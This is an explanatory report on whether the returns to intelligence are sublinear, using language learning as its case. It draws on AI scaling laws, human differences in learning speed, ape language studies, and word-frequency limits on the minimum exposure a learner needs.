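# Are the returns to intelligence sublinear in tasks such as language learning?

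## What does it mean for returns to intelligence to be sublinear?

The returns to intelligence on a task are how much performance improves as the learner becomes larger or more capable. They are sublinear when doubling the learner's size or capability less than doubles its performance. Language learning is a good test case because children and machines both do it, and researchers can count the words each is exposed to. Suppose a learner needs 100 million words to reach a working command of a language, and is then made ten times larger. If it now needs 10 million words, its learning speed has gone up tenfold, in proportion to its size, so the returns are linear. If it needs 33 million, its speed has gone up only threefold, so the returns are sublinear. If it needs 90 million, they are more sublinear still, because its speed has gone up by only about 11%.

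The phrase "returns to intelligence" draws on economics, where the marginal return to labour or capital is the output added by one more worker or machine. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, extended the idea to intelligence and asked what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little by hiring pilots. The likely limits he lists include data and the speed of the outside world, and a language learner faces both. However intelligent learners are, they can't deduce that the Welsh for "milk" is *llaeth*; somebody has to tell them. Most of the argument about returns to intelligence has concerned forecasts about AI systems that improve themselves.

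### Parameters, tokens, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The model's size is its number of parameters. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more likely. The model's exposure is the number of tokens it processes during training. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so doubling both requires about four times as much compute.

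Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. A probability of 1 in 20 gives a loss of about 3 and 1 in 400 gives about 6, so lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text, and rates it highly for forecasting a model's strength after this first stage of training. Loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

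A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss, or some other score, from its size, data or compute. In 2020 a team at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as a power of each of these over many orders of magnitude. Dwyer (2026) points out in a review of the field, *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws*, that power laws have diminishing returns, so each further unit of parameters, data or compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reports, from the OpenAI charts, that lowering the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute. If quality is measured as one divided by loss, it grows as the 1/20 power of compute, so doubling it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Doubling it takes 2^13 (about 8,000) times the parameters or 2^11 (about 2,000) times the data.

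People now use "scaling" for almost any case where more resources give better results. But *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that clear scaling laws exist only for one combination of quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of text from a fixed source, and the loss on held-out text from that same source. How fast a model learns Welsh is not one of these quantities, so we can't assume that the exponent of 1/20 applies to it.

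### The shapes that returns can take

Elasticity puts a number on all this. It is the percentage change in output for a one percent change in input. Between two measurements,

elasticity = log(output ratio) ÷ log(input ratio).

The learner at the start of this section has an elasticity of 1 if a tenfold increase in size makes it ten times faster. If it becomes only three times faster, the elasticity is log 3 ÷ log 10, or 0.48. In the 90-million-word case, it is about 0.05. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, the elasticity is the slope. Returns are sublinear when the elasticity is below 1. In this report, steep scaling means an elasticity of 1 or more, or a jump from near-failure to near-success over a small range of input.

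A single elasticity describes the whole curve only when the curve is a power law. Other shapes have a different slope at every point. Here are five invented learners, with learning speed in arbitrary units:

| Shape | Size 1 | Size 10 | Size 100 | Size 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power law, exponent ½ | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| S-shaped with a ceiling | 1 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
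| Threshold at size 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the power-law row, speed grows as the square root of size, so a learner a hundred times larger is ten times faster. That gain is sublinear but large, and speed keeps rising without limit as size increases. The logarithmic learner's speed also has no upper limit, but it gains the same fixed amount from every tenfold increase in size, so its elasticity shrinks towards zero. The S-shaped learner has an elasticity of 1.7 over the first tenfold increase, 0.3 over the second and practically zero over the third. Someone could therefore measure it correctly and report either steep scaling or no benefit from size, depending on whether they tested it only between sizes 1 and 10 or only above 100. The threshold learner has no meaningful elasticity at the step itself, where its speed jumps from zero to a positive value.

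Fits to real data tend to fall in the second row, with very different exponents. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on adding up lists of numbers. The chance of a right answer fell exponentially as the lists grew, and the paper measures capability by the length scale of that decline. It rose from about 26 numbers in the smallest model to about 364 in the largest, a 14-fold gain for 47 times the parameters. The fitted exponent was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling a model's size multiplies the length of list it can manage by about 1.6. The largest model was built from a different base model than the other four, so size may not explain the whole gain.

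Returns are much flatter for a skill closer to language. English speakers who have often heard "explain it to me" learn to avoid "explain me it", which linguists call statistical preemption. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) measured sensitivity to this effect in a family of models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It fitted a power law plus a constant, with an exponent of 0.092, so a tenfold increase in model size raises the part of the score that grows with size by about 24%. Sensitivity improved without sudden jumps across the range.

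### Size, exposure and the calendar

Arguments about returns often run together three quantities that can behave quite differently in one and the same learner.

Returns to size or ability are the gains from changing the learner while holding the task fixed. If the square-root learner above needs 100 million words at size 1, it needs 32 million at size 10 and 10 million at size 100. Returns to exposure are the gains from giving the same learner more language. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* compares a model to a telescope, with size as the aperture and the amount of data as the exposure time. Increasing either lets an astronomer resolve finer detail. Size and data trade off because both use the same compute. But we can't infer the slope of returns to exposure from the slope of returns to size, and a debate about whether bigger brains learn faster is about returns to size.

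*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) measures returns to exposure. It uses an item response model, in which the chance that a child says a word is an S-shaped function of the child's ability minus the word's difficulty. If each new hour of speech counted the same as the last, the odds of producing a given word would rise in direct proportion to accumulated experience, an exponent of 1. Fits to 1,841 children gave exponents between 10.6 and 13.3, while language models trained on speech to children stayed close to 1. Children's returns to exposure are therefore superlinear, but this doesn't show that the returns to intelligence are steep. The model tracks experience by the child's age, and between the first birthday and the third a child's memory and processing speed improve along with the number of words heard. Some of the apparent return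 to exposure may come from the child becoming a better learner, and Frank lists maturation among the possible causes.

Returns to calendar time combine the growth of inputs with the returns to those inputs. *The Scaling Paradox* cites estimates, current in early 2025, that training compute was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together, these made effective compute grow about twelvefold a year. One divided by loss grows as the 1/20 power of effective compute, so it improves by about 13% a year and nearly doubles in five years. This progress is exponential despite severely diminishing returns, because the input grows so quickly. Forethought concludes that AI progress is impressive as a function of time even if it is not as a function of resources. A steep chart of progress over time is therefore not evidence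 for or against sublinear returns.

### Why the unit decides the answer

Saying that something has doubled requires a scale with a true zero, which IQ lacks. Test designers convert raw scores to a scale that ranks people against each other, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. They could have set the average at 200 without changing anybody's rank. A person with an IQ of 140 would then have 240 and a person with 70 would have 170, so "twice the IQ" would become 1.4 times. An elasticity with IQ as its input therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of average. In a forum thread, *Why do people think intelligence will be easy*, one commenter supposed that AI might level off at ten times average adult human intelligence, and another replied, "There are no natural units of intelligence!" The reply is correct, and it invalidates many confident statements on both sides.

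Parameters, compute, words of exposure, hours and the length of a task do have true zeros. Frank built his model on words heard and words known for this reason, since only quantities with a true zero can go through a logarithm and come out meaning something. Accuracy has a true zero as well, but it also has a ceiling at 100%, and near the ceiling it hides almost everything. Suppose that a translation model makes a mistake in one word out of a hundred, and that every doubling in size halves its error rate:

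| Relative size | Words right | Passage with an even chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.00% | 69 words |
| 2 | 99.50% | 138 words |
| 4 | 99.75% | 277 words |
| 8 | 99.88% | 554 words |
| 16 | 99.94% | 1,109 words |

The last column assumes that mistakes are independent, so the chance of a passage without mistakes is the per-word accuracy raised to the power of the number of words. When model size increases sixteenfold, accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, an elasticity of 0.003, while passage length rises sixteenfold, an elasticity of 1. These numbers are invented, but the addition experiment has the same structure. Based only on its fitted rates of decline, the smallest model would get about 93% of two-number sums right and the largest 99%. On lists of a hundred numbers, they would score about 2% and 76%.

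Loss has a similar problem. Measuring performance as one divided by loss treats zero loss as the target, which no model can reach because text contains real randomness. Frank writes the law for data as L = E + B/D^β, where D is the amount of text, B and β are fitted numbers, and E is the loss that would remain however much text the model had read. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 and E is 1.7. Halving the removable part brings the loss to 1.85, which is an improvement of 8% measured by one divided by loss, but 100% measured by one divided by removable loss. The fall from 6 to 3 also looks different when converted to probabilities, because the typical probability of the right token rose from 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. A twentyfold improvement for a millionfold increase in compute is an elasticity of about 0.2 instead of 0.05. That is still well below one, so returns are sublinear by either measure,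 but the diminishing returns look "extreme" partly because of the measure used.

*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) observes that a single curve for overall loss averages over many kinds of text, and that scale may help some more than others. A model's grammar and its knowledge of rare words may therefore improve at different rates.

### The two views

The case for sublinear returns starts from the scaling laws. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that returns to raw compute diminish so much that even companies able to scale exponentially faster than their rivals will end up with little advantage in capability. Their model assumes next-token prediction on a fixed distribution of text, so it doesn't cover a company that changes what its models learn from. The AI researcher François Chollet makes a more general argument, quoted in the economist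 Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion: "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." On this view, making a mind smarter is like making a ball rounder, and a ball can only get so round. Smith thinks this may be true of individual minds but still expects large gains from AI, partly because data centres can run many copies at once. But the gain from extra copies is a return to the number of learners, and it doesn't reduce how many sentences each one has to read to learn Welsh.

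For language learning, this view predicts that a learner ten times larger needs less exposure, perhaps half or a third as much, and that further increases in size help less as the learner approaches the minimum exposure the language requires.

The case for steep returns is based on what learners can do. Amodei thinks that major discoveries in biology could come ten or more times faster with many more talented researchers, since a small number of people make most of these discoveries, often years after they first became possible. His argument is at least as much about the number of researchers as about their intelligence. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) suggests how such results could coexist with the scaling laws. People care about loss because of the tasks it makes solvable, and the number of tasks that become solvable per unit of loss may rise as loss approaches its floor.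 If it rises fast enough, it cancels the diminishing returns, and the total number of solvable tasks grows in proportion to size. The essay presents this as a guess and doesn't measure how many tasks become solvable per unit of loss or how fast that number rises.

In language learning, the steep view predicts that at some level of intelligence, a modest set of materials, such as a grammar book, a dictionary and a few thousand sentences, goes from nearly useless to sufficient. It also predicts that the length of text a learner can handle without a mistake grows at least as fast as the learner's intelligence.

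Much of this is compatible with the sublinear view, as the example of the invented translators shows: one side can cite the middle column and the other the last. The two views disagree about how much exposure a learner needs to reach a given skill. Returns are steep if a learner made ten times larger, with nothing else changed, reaches the same skill with a tenth of the words or fewer, and sublinear if it needs more than a tenth.

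## How much does language learning speed vary with intelligence in humans and other animals?

The evidence from people and animals comes from existing differences between learners, because nobody can enlarge a child's brain tenfold and measure how many words the child then needs to learn a language. Among people whose progress has been timed, fast learners learn languages roughly twice as quickly as slow ones. Chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, never learn a language.

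### First languages

Children's early vocabularies vary widely. Kidd and Donnelly (2020), in *Individual Differences in First Language Acquisition*, describe a large Australian study of twelve-month-olds whose spoken vocabularies ranged from 0 to 57 words, with a median of 3.

That child knew 19 times as many words as the median child but was learning only roughly 1.3 times as fast. Children's word learning accelerates so sharply that a lead of a few months can produce a much larger vocabulary. Frank's exponents of 10.6 to 13.3 imply that the median child would need only 25% to 32% more experience to catch up (19 to the power 1/13.3 is 1.25, and to the power 1/10.6 it is 1.32). At twelve months, that is a lead of three or four months. The calculation is rough because the exponents describe the odds of saying a single word.

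Intelligence explains only part of even this difference. Kidd and Donnelly cite twin studies that attribute 25–60% of the variation in vocabulary to genes, with the share rising as children grow. For grammar at ages two and three, genes account for 27–43% of the variation and the twins' shared environment for another 47–56%. These percentages are shares of the variation among children and don't measure how large it is. The genes also might not act through general intelligence.

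Children also differ in how much speech they hear. Among 29 low-income Spanish-speaking families in the United States, the number of words that adults addressed to a child each day varied by as much as 18-fold. Children who heard more at 18 months recognised words faster, and the faster children had larger vocabularies at 24 months. A child who seems quick may therefore have heard more speech, which may also have made the child quicker.

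Children's memory ability is hard to separate from their knowledge of words. Children who are good at repeating nonsense words tend to have large vocabularies. The longitudinal data that Kidd and Donnelly review suggest this is more likely because knowing more words makes nonsense words easier to repeat. Psychologists long thought the reason was that a better short-term memory for sounds helps children learn words.

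Despite this variation, most children become fluent. Norbury, Gooch and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Nonverbal Ability on Prevalence and Clinical Presentation of Language Disorder*, assessed English children aged five and six. About 7.6% had a language disorder with no known cause, and another 2.3% had one alongside an intellectual disability or a medical diagnosis. Among the children with unexplained disorders, those with low-average non-verbal IQ had no worse language problems than those with average IQ. The percentages depend on the researchers' cutoff for a disorder, but about nine in ten children were above it, across a wide range of general ability.

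One possible reason is that much of a first language is learned implicitly, by picking up patterns without trying to. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports four experiments that tested the same people repeatedly on hidden sequences of movements. Everyone learned, but no one was consistently better at it than anyone else, even though the same people differed reliably in working memory and processing speed. If children absorb grammar in a similar way, greater intelligence would help them little. But learning a sequence of movements is very different from learning a language, and the experiments may have missed people with rare talents or difficulties.

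### Second languages

Adults learning a second language rely more on deliberate study, so intelligence ought to matter more. Psychologists measure language aptitude by testing skills such as remembering new sounds and working out grammatical rules from examples. *The Construct Validity of Language Aptitude* (Li, 2016) combined 66 studies of 13,035 learners. Aptitude overlapped with intelligence but was distinct from it. Its correlation with overall proficiency was about 0.49, which means that about 24% of the variation in proficiency (0.49 squared) was associated with aptitude. Aptitude was a much weaker predictor of vocabulary, which makes sense if vocabulary consists largely of arbitrary facts like the meaning of *llaeth*.

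A correlation of 0.49 is substantial for psychology, but it isn't an elasticity. Suppose that learners need 1,000 hours on average to reach some level, and that aptitude has a correlation of −0.5 with those hours. A learner one standard deviation above average in aptitude then needs 50 fewer hours than average if the standard deviation of hours is 100, but 200 fewer if it is 400. The correlation is the same in both cases, so we need data on actual hours to work out how much time aptitude saves.

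The Foreign Service Institute (FSI), which trains American diplomats, has taught languages for more than 70 years. FSI (2020) puts the average time to professional working proficiency (level 3 on the US government's scale) at 600–750 class hours for languages close to English, such as Danish and French. The US Department of State lists 1,100 hours for harder languages such as Polish and Hindi, and 2,200 for Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

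These are averages over students. Auburn University's *Evaluating Spoken Language* includes an older FSI table that splits the expected speaking levels by aptitude. For the hardest group of languages, it gives:

| Hours of training | Minimum aptitude | Average aptitude | Superior aptitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 1 | 1+ | 1+ |
| 1,320 | 1+ | 2 | 2+ |
| 2,400–2,760 | 2+ | 3 | 3+ |

A student of superior aptitude reaches level 2+ after 1,320 hours, and a student of minimum aptitude after 2,400 to 2,760 hours, which is 1.8 to 2.1 times as long. In the next hardest group of languages, which includes Russian and Thai, average students reach level 2 after 720 hours and minimum-aptitude students after 1,320 hours, which is 1.8 times as long.

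The checkpoints are far apart, so these ratios are imprecise. The superior student could have reached 2+ at any time after hour 720, and the minimum-aptitude student at any time after hour 1,320, so the true ratio could be anywhere from just above 1 to 3.8. The table also lists expected levels, which were meant for planning courses. A record of how long each student took would be more informative.

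Even so, learning time seems to depend more on the language than on the student. An English speaker needs about 3.7 times as many hours to learn Japanese as to learn Danish (2,200 versus 600). Most of that difference presumably comes from prior knowledge, since Danish shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with English.

Selection hides some of the difference between students. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual Volume 13* (2004) told officials to use an aptitude test when choosing whom to train. A score of 50 usually indicated that a candidate could succeed in one category of languages, and 60 that they could do acceptable work in another. There was "no hard-and-fast rule", but a process like this keeps many of the slowest learners out of the classroom. "Minimum aptitude" in the table therefore probably means the minimum among people selected for training.

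Others drop out later. The University of Tennessee's *How Long Does it Take to Become Proficient?* cites similar estimates from the company Language Testing International, based on people who completed intensive courses, taught individually or in groups of up to four. The figures exclude people who gave up, so the ratio of slow learners' times to fast learners' times must be larger in the whole population than in these tables. Some people might never reach level 3, which would make the ratio infinite.

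Selection also weakens correlations. If aptitude and proficiency have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population, and a school admits only the top half by aptitude, the correlation among its students falls to about 0.33. It falls because the students differ less in aptitude, even though aptitude affects each student's proficiency as much as before.

### Practice with the starting point removed

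Fast learners may also simply have started ahead. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate*, tried to separate the two. They used 27 sets of data from educational software, with 1.3 million attempts at problems by nearly 7,000 students in mathematics, science, computing and languages. For each student and skill, they fitted a straight line:

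log-odds of a right answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong, so a 50% chance of being right is 0 and an 80% chance is 1.39. The starting level and the learning rate could both vary between students.

A typical student got 65% right on the first attempt, gained 0.09 log-odds with each further attempt, and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. Students at the 25th percentile for starting level needed about 13 attempts, compared with about 4 at the 75th percentile. When students were ranked by learning rate instead, those at the same percentiles needed about 8 and 7 attempts. Apart from differences in starting level, then, the student at the 75th percentile learned only about 1.15 times as fast as the student at the 25th.

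Several groups have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, confirmed it for more than 15,000 users of their company's mathematics software. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, studied 7,161 students on their company's platform, where language models write the exercises. The slower quartile needed 8.25 attempts and the faster quartile needed 7.01, a ratio of 1.18. In college chemistry, *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found nearly parallel learning curves for students who began at 54% and at 69%.

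But all these studies use much the same model, which may understate how much learning rates differ between students. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, refitted 20 of the original data sets using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread in starting level barely changed, but the estimated spread in learning rate rose in 18 of the 20 data sets, with a median increase of 118%.

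We should expect this, partly because people improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line fitted to a student's first five attempts is steeper than one fitted to fifty. Many programs also let students move on once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners leave after a few attempts and slow learners supply most of the data. In one data set, 16% of the practice sequences contained 80% of the attempts. Lee and colleagues don't try to determine how much each mechanism contributes.

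Their results for language learning are more striking than the median. In a data set of 161 college students using a language tutor, they separated sequences of up to ten attempts from longer ones. The average learning rate was 0.081 in the long sequences, with a standard deviation between students of 0.030, and 0.109 in the short sequences, with a standard deviation of 0.104. The standard deviation in the short sequences is nearly as large as the average, so some students learn much faster than average while others hardly improve.

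The correction is smaller across all the data sets. In the full data, the median standard deviation was 0.025, around a learning rate of 0.088. If learning rates follow a bell curve, the student at the upper quartile learns about 1.5 times as fast as the one at the lower quartile. Raising the standard deviation by 118%, and the average rate to the 0.126 that Lee and colleagues found with ten attempts, gives a ratio of about 1.8. Combining medians like this is crude, but it suggests that the original ratio of 1.15 was too small and that the middle half of students still differ by less than a factor of two.

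Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the model measures learning only from the first practice problem, after the lesson. Refitting the model can't solve this problem. Suppose two students who know nothing about the German dative hear the same explanation. One understands it at once and gets 75% of the first problems right, while the other gets 40%. If they then improve at the same pace, the model gives them the same learning rate and attributes the whole difference to what they knew at the start. Intelligence might be expected to help most with learning from an explanation, which this method leaves out.

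How much learning speed varies also depends on the setting. *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, by Koedinger's team at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that its data come from systems that keep students engaged and give immediate feedback. Good teaching may do some of the work for slower students that faster students do for themselves. Differences in speed might be much larger among students working alone from a Welsh grammar book, without that help.

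### The jump between species

In the 1970s Herbert Terrace's team at Columbia University raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who used sign language. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's sign combinations. Nim had learned about 125 signs in 44 months, but the average length of his utterances stayed between one and two signs. Videotapes showed that he often repeated what his teachers had just signed. A typical child of the same age knows thousands of words and talks in sentences.

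The gap is narrower for comprehension. In *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child* (1993), Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave 660 unfamiliar spoken requests to Kanzi, an eight-year-old bonobo, and to Alia, a two-year-old girl. Kanzi carried out 72% correctly and Alia 66%. So an ape can understand simple sentences about as well as a toddler. But a toddler goes on to master the rest of the language, which Kanzi never did, though he lived to 44.

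This is hard to reconcile with any smooth power law in brain size. If learning speed were proportional to brain size, a chimpanzee or bonobo would learn a third as fast as a child and would talk like a four-year-old child at age 12. If speed grew as the square of brain size, it would learn a ninth as fast and reach that level at 36. Kanzi had enough time to reach it at either speed, but apes seem to stop at a low level, like the threshold learner in the earlier table. They may instead be slow learners whose brains lose their early flexibility before they have learned enough.

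If apes and people lie on an S-shaped curve like Frank's, intelligence could make a large difference to language learning between the two species but only a small one among people. On such a curve, an ape whose ability is four units of log-odds below the difficulty of grammar would have a 2% chance of mastering it. A person four units above that difficulty would have a 98% chance, and a person eight units above it would have a 99.97% chance.

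That explanation puts apes and people on a single scale of intelligence, and they may not belong on one. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum post that its author labels "free speculation", suggests that people have an innate capacity for complex language that other animals lack, and are otherwise perhaps 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. In that case learning speed would be more like a product:

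speed = language equipment × (general ability)^b,

where the equipment is 1 for people and 0 for apes. With b at ½, a person with twice the general ability of another learns about 1.4 times as fast. An ape's speed is zero whatever its general ability. Apes and people would differ in exactly the way they do, and the jump would reveal nothing about b.

People who are bad at recognising faces can be good at algebra, though both abilities depend on the brain. Communication could likewise be separate from intelligence, although one commenter objected that "it takes place in the brain not the kidneys." Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, provides better evidence on whether language depends on general intelligence. People who have it typically have IQs around 60, yet most speak fluently and use language far beyond any ape's, though they start late and their grammar is often behind their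 age. This favours the view that humans have special equipment for language, although a person with an IQ of 60 may still be well above an ape on a single scale of intelligence.

The contrast between apes and children is weak evidence that a learner far more intelligent than a person would learn languages far faster. If apes and people lie on one S-shaped curve, people are already near the top of it for grammar, and more intelligence would add little. If the jump in ability from apes to people came from a specialized mechanism, making a learner more intelligent wouldn't repeat it.

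### What the human range can tell us

The FSI table suggests that superior students learn twice as fast as minimum-aptitude students, but calculating an elasticity also requires the ratio of their abilities. The elasticity would be 1 if superior students had twice the ability, 0.3 if they had ten times the ability, and 3.8 if they had only 1.2 times. Aptitude scores can't provide this ratio because, like IQ scores, they have no true zero. One proposal is that IQ tracks the logarithm of compute, which would provide the missing scale if correct.

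Brain size does have a true zero, but it varies little. Kidd and Donnelly found that it differs by up to twofold among people, and most people are much closer together than that. *Meta-Analysis of Associations Between Human Brain Volume and Intelligence Differences* (Pietschnig et al., 2015) combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of only 0.24 between brain size and IQ, so brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ.

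If people's abilities grew with brain size as slowly as the language-model scores in the previous section grew with parameters, a 20% larger brain would improve performance by between 2% (with the exponent of 0.092) and 13% (with 0.69). People's abilities differ by far more than that, so most of the differences must come from something other than size, such as how well the brain is wired or what the person has practised. Comparing a bright student with a dull one is therefore a poor guide to how a learner's size affects its performance.

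Some assumptions allow a rough estimate of the elasticity of learning speed with respect to brain size. Suppose that one standard deviation of brain size is 10%, that IQ has a correlation of 0.5 with the speed of learning a second language, and that the twofold difference in speed between FSI's minimum and superior students spans three standard deviations. Then one standard deviation of speed is about 26%, since 1.26 cubed is 2. A person with a 10% larger brain is on average 0.24 standard deviations higher in IQ, and so about 0.12 standard deviations higher in speed, or about 3% faster. The elasticity is therefore about 0.3, well below the value of 1 that would indicate linear returns.

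But that slope doesn't hold for other animals. A chimpanzee's brain is a third the size of ours, so an elasticity of 0.3 wrongly predicts that a chimpanzee would learn a language at about 72% of our speed.

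## How little exposure could the best possible learner need?

Even the best possible learner can't deduce arbitrary words like *llaeth*, so it has to wait for the rare ones to turn up. It also can't extract more information about the language than its input contains. Rough estimates of these two limits show how much faster than humans a learner could be.

### Waiting for a rare word

Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about ten times as often as the hundredth. Gerlach and Altmann (2012), in *Stochastic model for the vocabulary growth in natural languages*, fitted word frequencies from millions of digitised books and found that, among common English words, the word of rank r makes up about 0.0922/r of the text. If that held for rarer words too, the word of rank 10,000 would appear about once in 110,000 words.

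A learner that has to meet this word ten times needs about 1.1 million words of exposure, while one that has to meet it only once needs about 110,000. The exposure needed scales linearly with the number of meetings required.

These are averages, and chance reduces the advantage. If words turn up at random, the one-meeting learner still has a 37% chance of not having met the word after 110,000 words. To be 95% sure of knowing it, this learner needs about 330,000 words and the ten-meeting learner about 1.7 million. The advantage falls to about fivefold because the reading needed for ten meetings varies less, in proportion to its average, than the reading needed for one.

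Real words also become rare faster than Zipf's law implies. Gerlach and Altmann found that beyond rank 7,873, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to the 1.77th power of its rank. At that rate, the 10,000th most common word appears about once in 130,000 words, and the 60,000th about once in 3.1 million. Nation, in *How much input do you need to learn the most frequent 9,000 words?*, counted word families (a word together with its inflected and derived forms) in novels. A learner must read 171,000 words to meet the families in the second thousand an average of about 12 times each, and about 3 million words to do the same for the ninth thousand, or one meeting per 250,000 words. These averages exclude the families that never appeared, about 200 in each thousand.

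How many times people need to meet a word depends on how well they have to know it. Nation cites one study in which readers had to meet a word at least eight times for an even chance of remembering it three months later, and another in which richer knowledge took at least ten meetings. Young children come to need far fewer meetings as they grow. Frank notes that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times at the zoo. Since every learner needs at least one meeting, a second-language reader could become at most about ten times more efficient on each word, and a preschooler has less to gain.

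### Learning a whole vocabulary

The rarest words determine how long it takes to learn a whole vocabulary. *Stochastic dynamics of lexicon learning in an uncertain and nonuniform world* (Reisenauer, Smith and Blythe, 2013) derives a formula for the time it takes to hear every word at least once. If 60,000 words follow Zipf's law, the average wait for the rarest one is about 695,000 words. Thousands of others are nearly as rare, and some of them will, by chance, take much longer than average to appear. To be 99% sure of having heard them all, a learner needs to hear about 9 million words, or 13 times that average wait.

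A learner with a perfect memory can reach this minimum by elimination. When it first hears a word, it notes every meaning that fits the situation, then rules out any that don't fit when it hears the word again. It also assumes that no two words share a meaning, so each word it learns narrows the options for the rest. In simulations this learner finished about as soon as it had heard every word once, so extra intelligence would gain it almost nothing. With 60,000 words, it would take longer only if the most common wrong meaning came up in at least 99.99% of a word's uses. The model does make the task easier by assuming that the right meaning is always among the candidates.

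*Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (Holehouse and Blythe, 2018) estimates that a child hears between 32 million and 142 million words by age 18, which is 3.5 to 16 times the 9-million-word minimum. But if the frequencies of rare words fall as steeply as Gerlach and Altmann measured, the same formula gives a minimum of about 39 million words, which is more than the child at the low end hears. People know the common words and whichever rare ones they happened to meet, so they don't all know the same 60,000.

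It therefore makes sense to fix the exposure and ask how many words a learner ends up knowing. Heaps' law describes how the number of different words grows with the length of a text:

different words = C × (total words)^b,

where C is a constant and b is between 0 and 1. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) explains that this follows from Zipf's law under mild assumptions. The law holds for spontaneous conversation too, according to *On the physical origin of linguistic laws and lognormality in speech*.

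If a learner has to meet a word n times to learn it, the number of words it knows depends only on its exposure divided by n. Cutting n to a tenth therefore has the same effect as ten times the exposure. Either multiplies the vocabulary by 10^b, which is 3.2 if b is 0.5 and 5 if b is 0.7. The gain from a better learner is linear in exposure saved but sublinear in words known.

This applies only to large vocabularies. In Gerlach and Altmann's fit, the number of words met at least n times is proportional to exposure divided by n among roughly the 8,000 most common English words, so b is 1. Beyond those words, b is 0.565. The table applies their curve to two learners and counts a word as known once the learner can expect to have met it often enough.

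| Words of exposure | Known, if ten meetings needed | Known, if one needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 92 | 920 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 920 | 8,600 | 9.3 |
| 1 million | 8,600 | 31,600 | 3.7 |
| 10 million | 31,600 | 116,000 | 3.7 |

The more efficient learner starts with ten times the other's vocabulary and ends with less than four times as much. The exponent b may fall further in still larger collections. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites an analysis of texts of up to about a billion words in which the exponent never rose with length and flattened in the largest texts. *Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* (2016) found that the exponent falls as the collection grows.

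People's vocabularies grow even more slowly in adulthood. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Words Do We Know?*, tested more than 220,000 people online and estimated that the average American knows 42,000 dictionary words at age 20 and 48,200 at 60. Exposure roughly triples between those ages. If b were 0.565, vocabulary would grow by 86%, but it grows by only 15%. Some of the shortfall arises because the test contained 61,800 words, which capped the estimates.

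The same data give another estimate of how far people are from the minimum. A 20-year-old's 42,000 words come to about 71,000 with plurals and other inflected forms. If that person has heard 16,000 words a day, they have heard about 117 million in total. On Gerlach and Altmann's curve, the 71,000th most common form should have turned up about 28 times in that many words. A learner that needed to meet each form only once could have reached the same vocabulary after about 4 million words. The gap is probably smaller than 28-fold, because names and misprints take up many places in a ranking based on books, so the rarest words people know are rarer than this estimate assumes. The test also counted a word as known if the person merely recognised it as real.

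### How much there is to know

Some meanings take more learning than others, but counting meetings treats each word as a single thing to learn. Measuring what a speaker knows in bits can account for this difference. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how many bits it takes to pick out what an English speaker knows from the possibilities a learner starts with.

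| Knowledge | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375–1,500 |
| Forms of words | 400,000 | 200,000–640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 12 million | 554,000–40 million |
| Frequencies of words | 80,000 | 40,000–120,000 |
| Grammar | 697 | 134–1,394 |
| Total | 12.5 million | 0.8–41 million |

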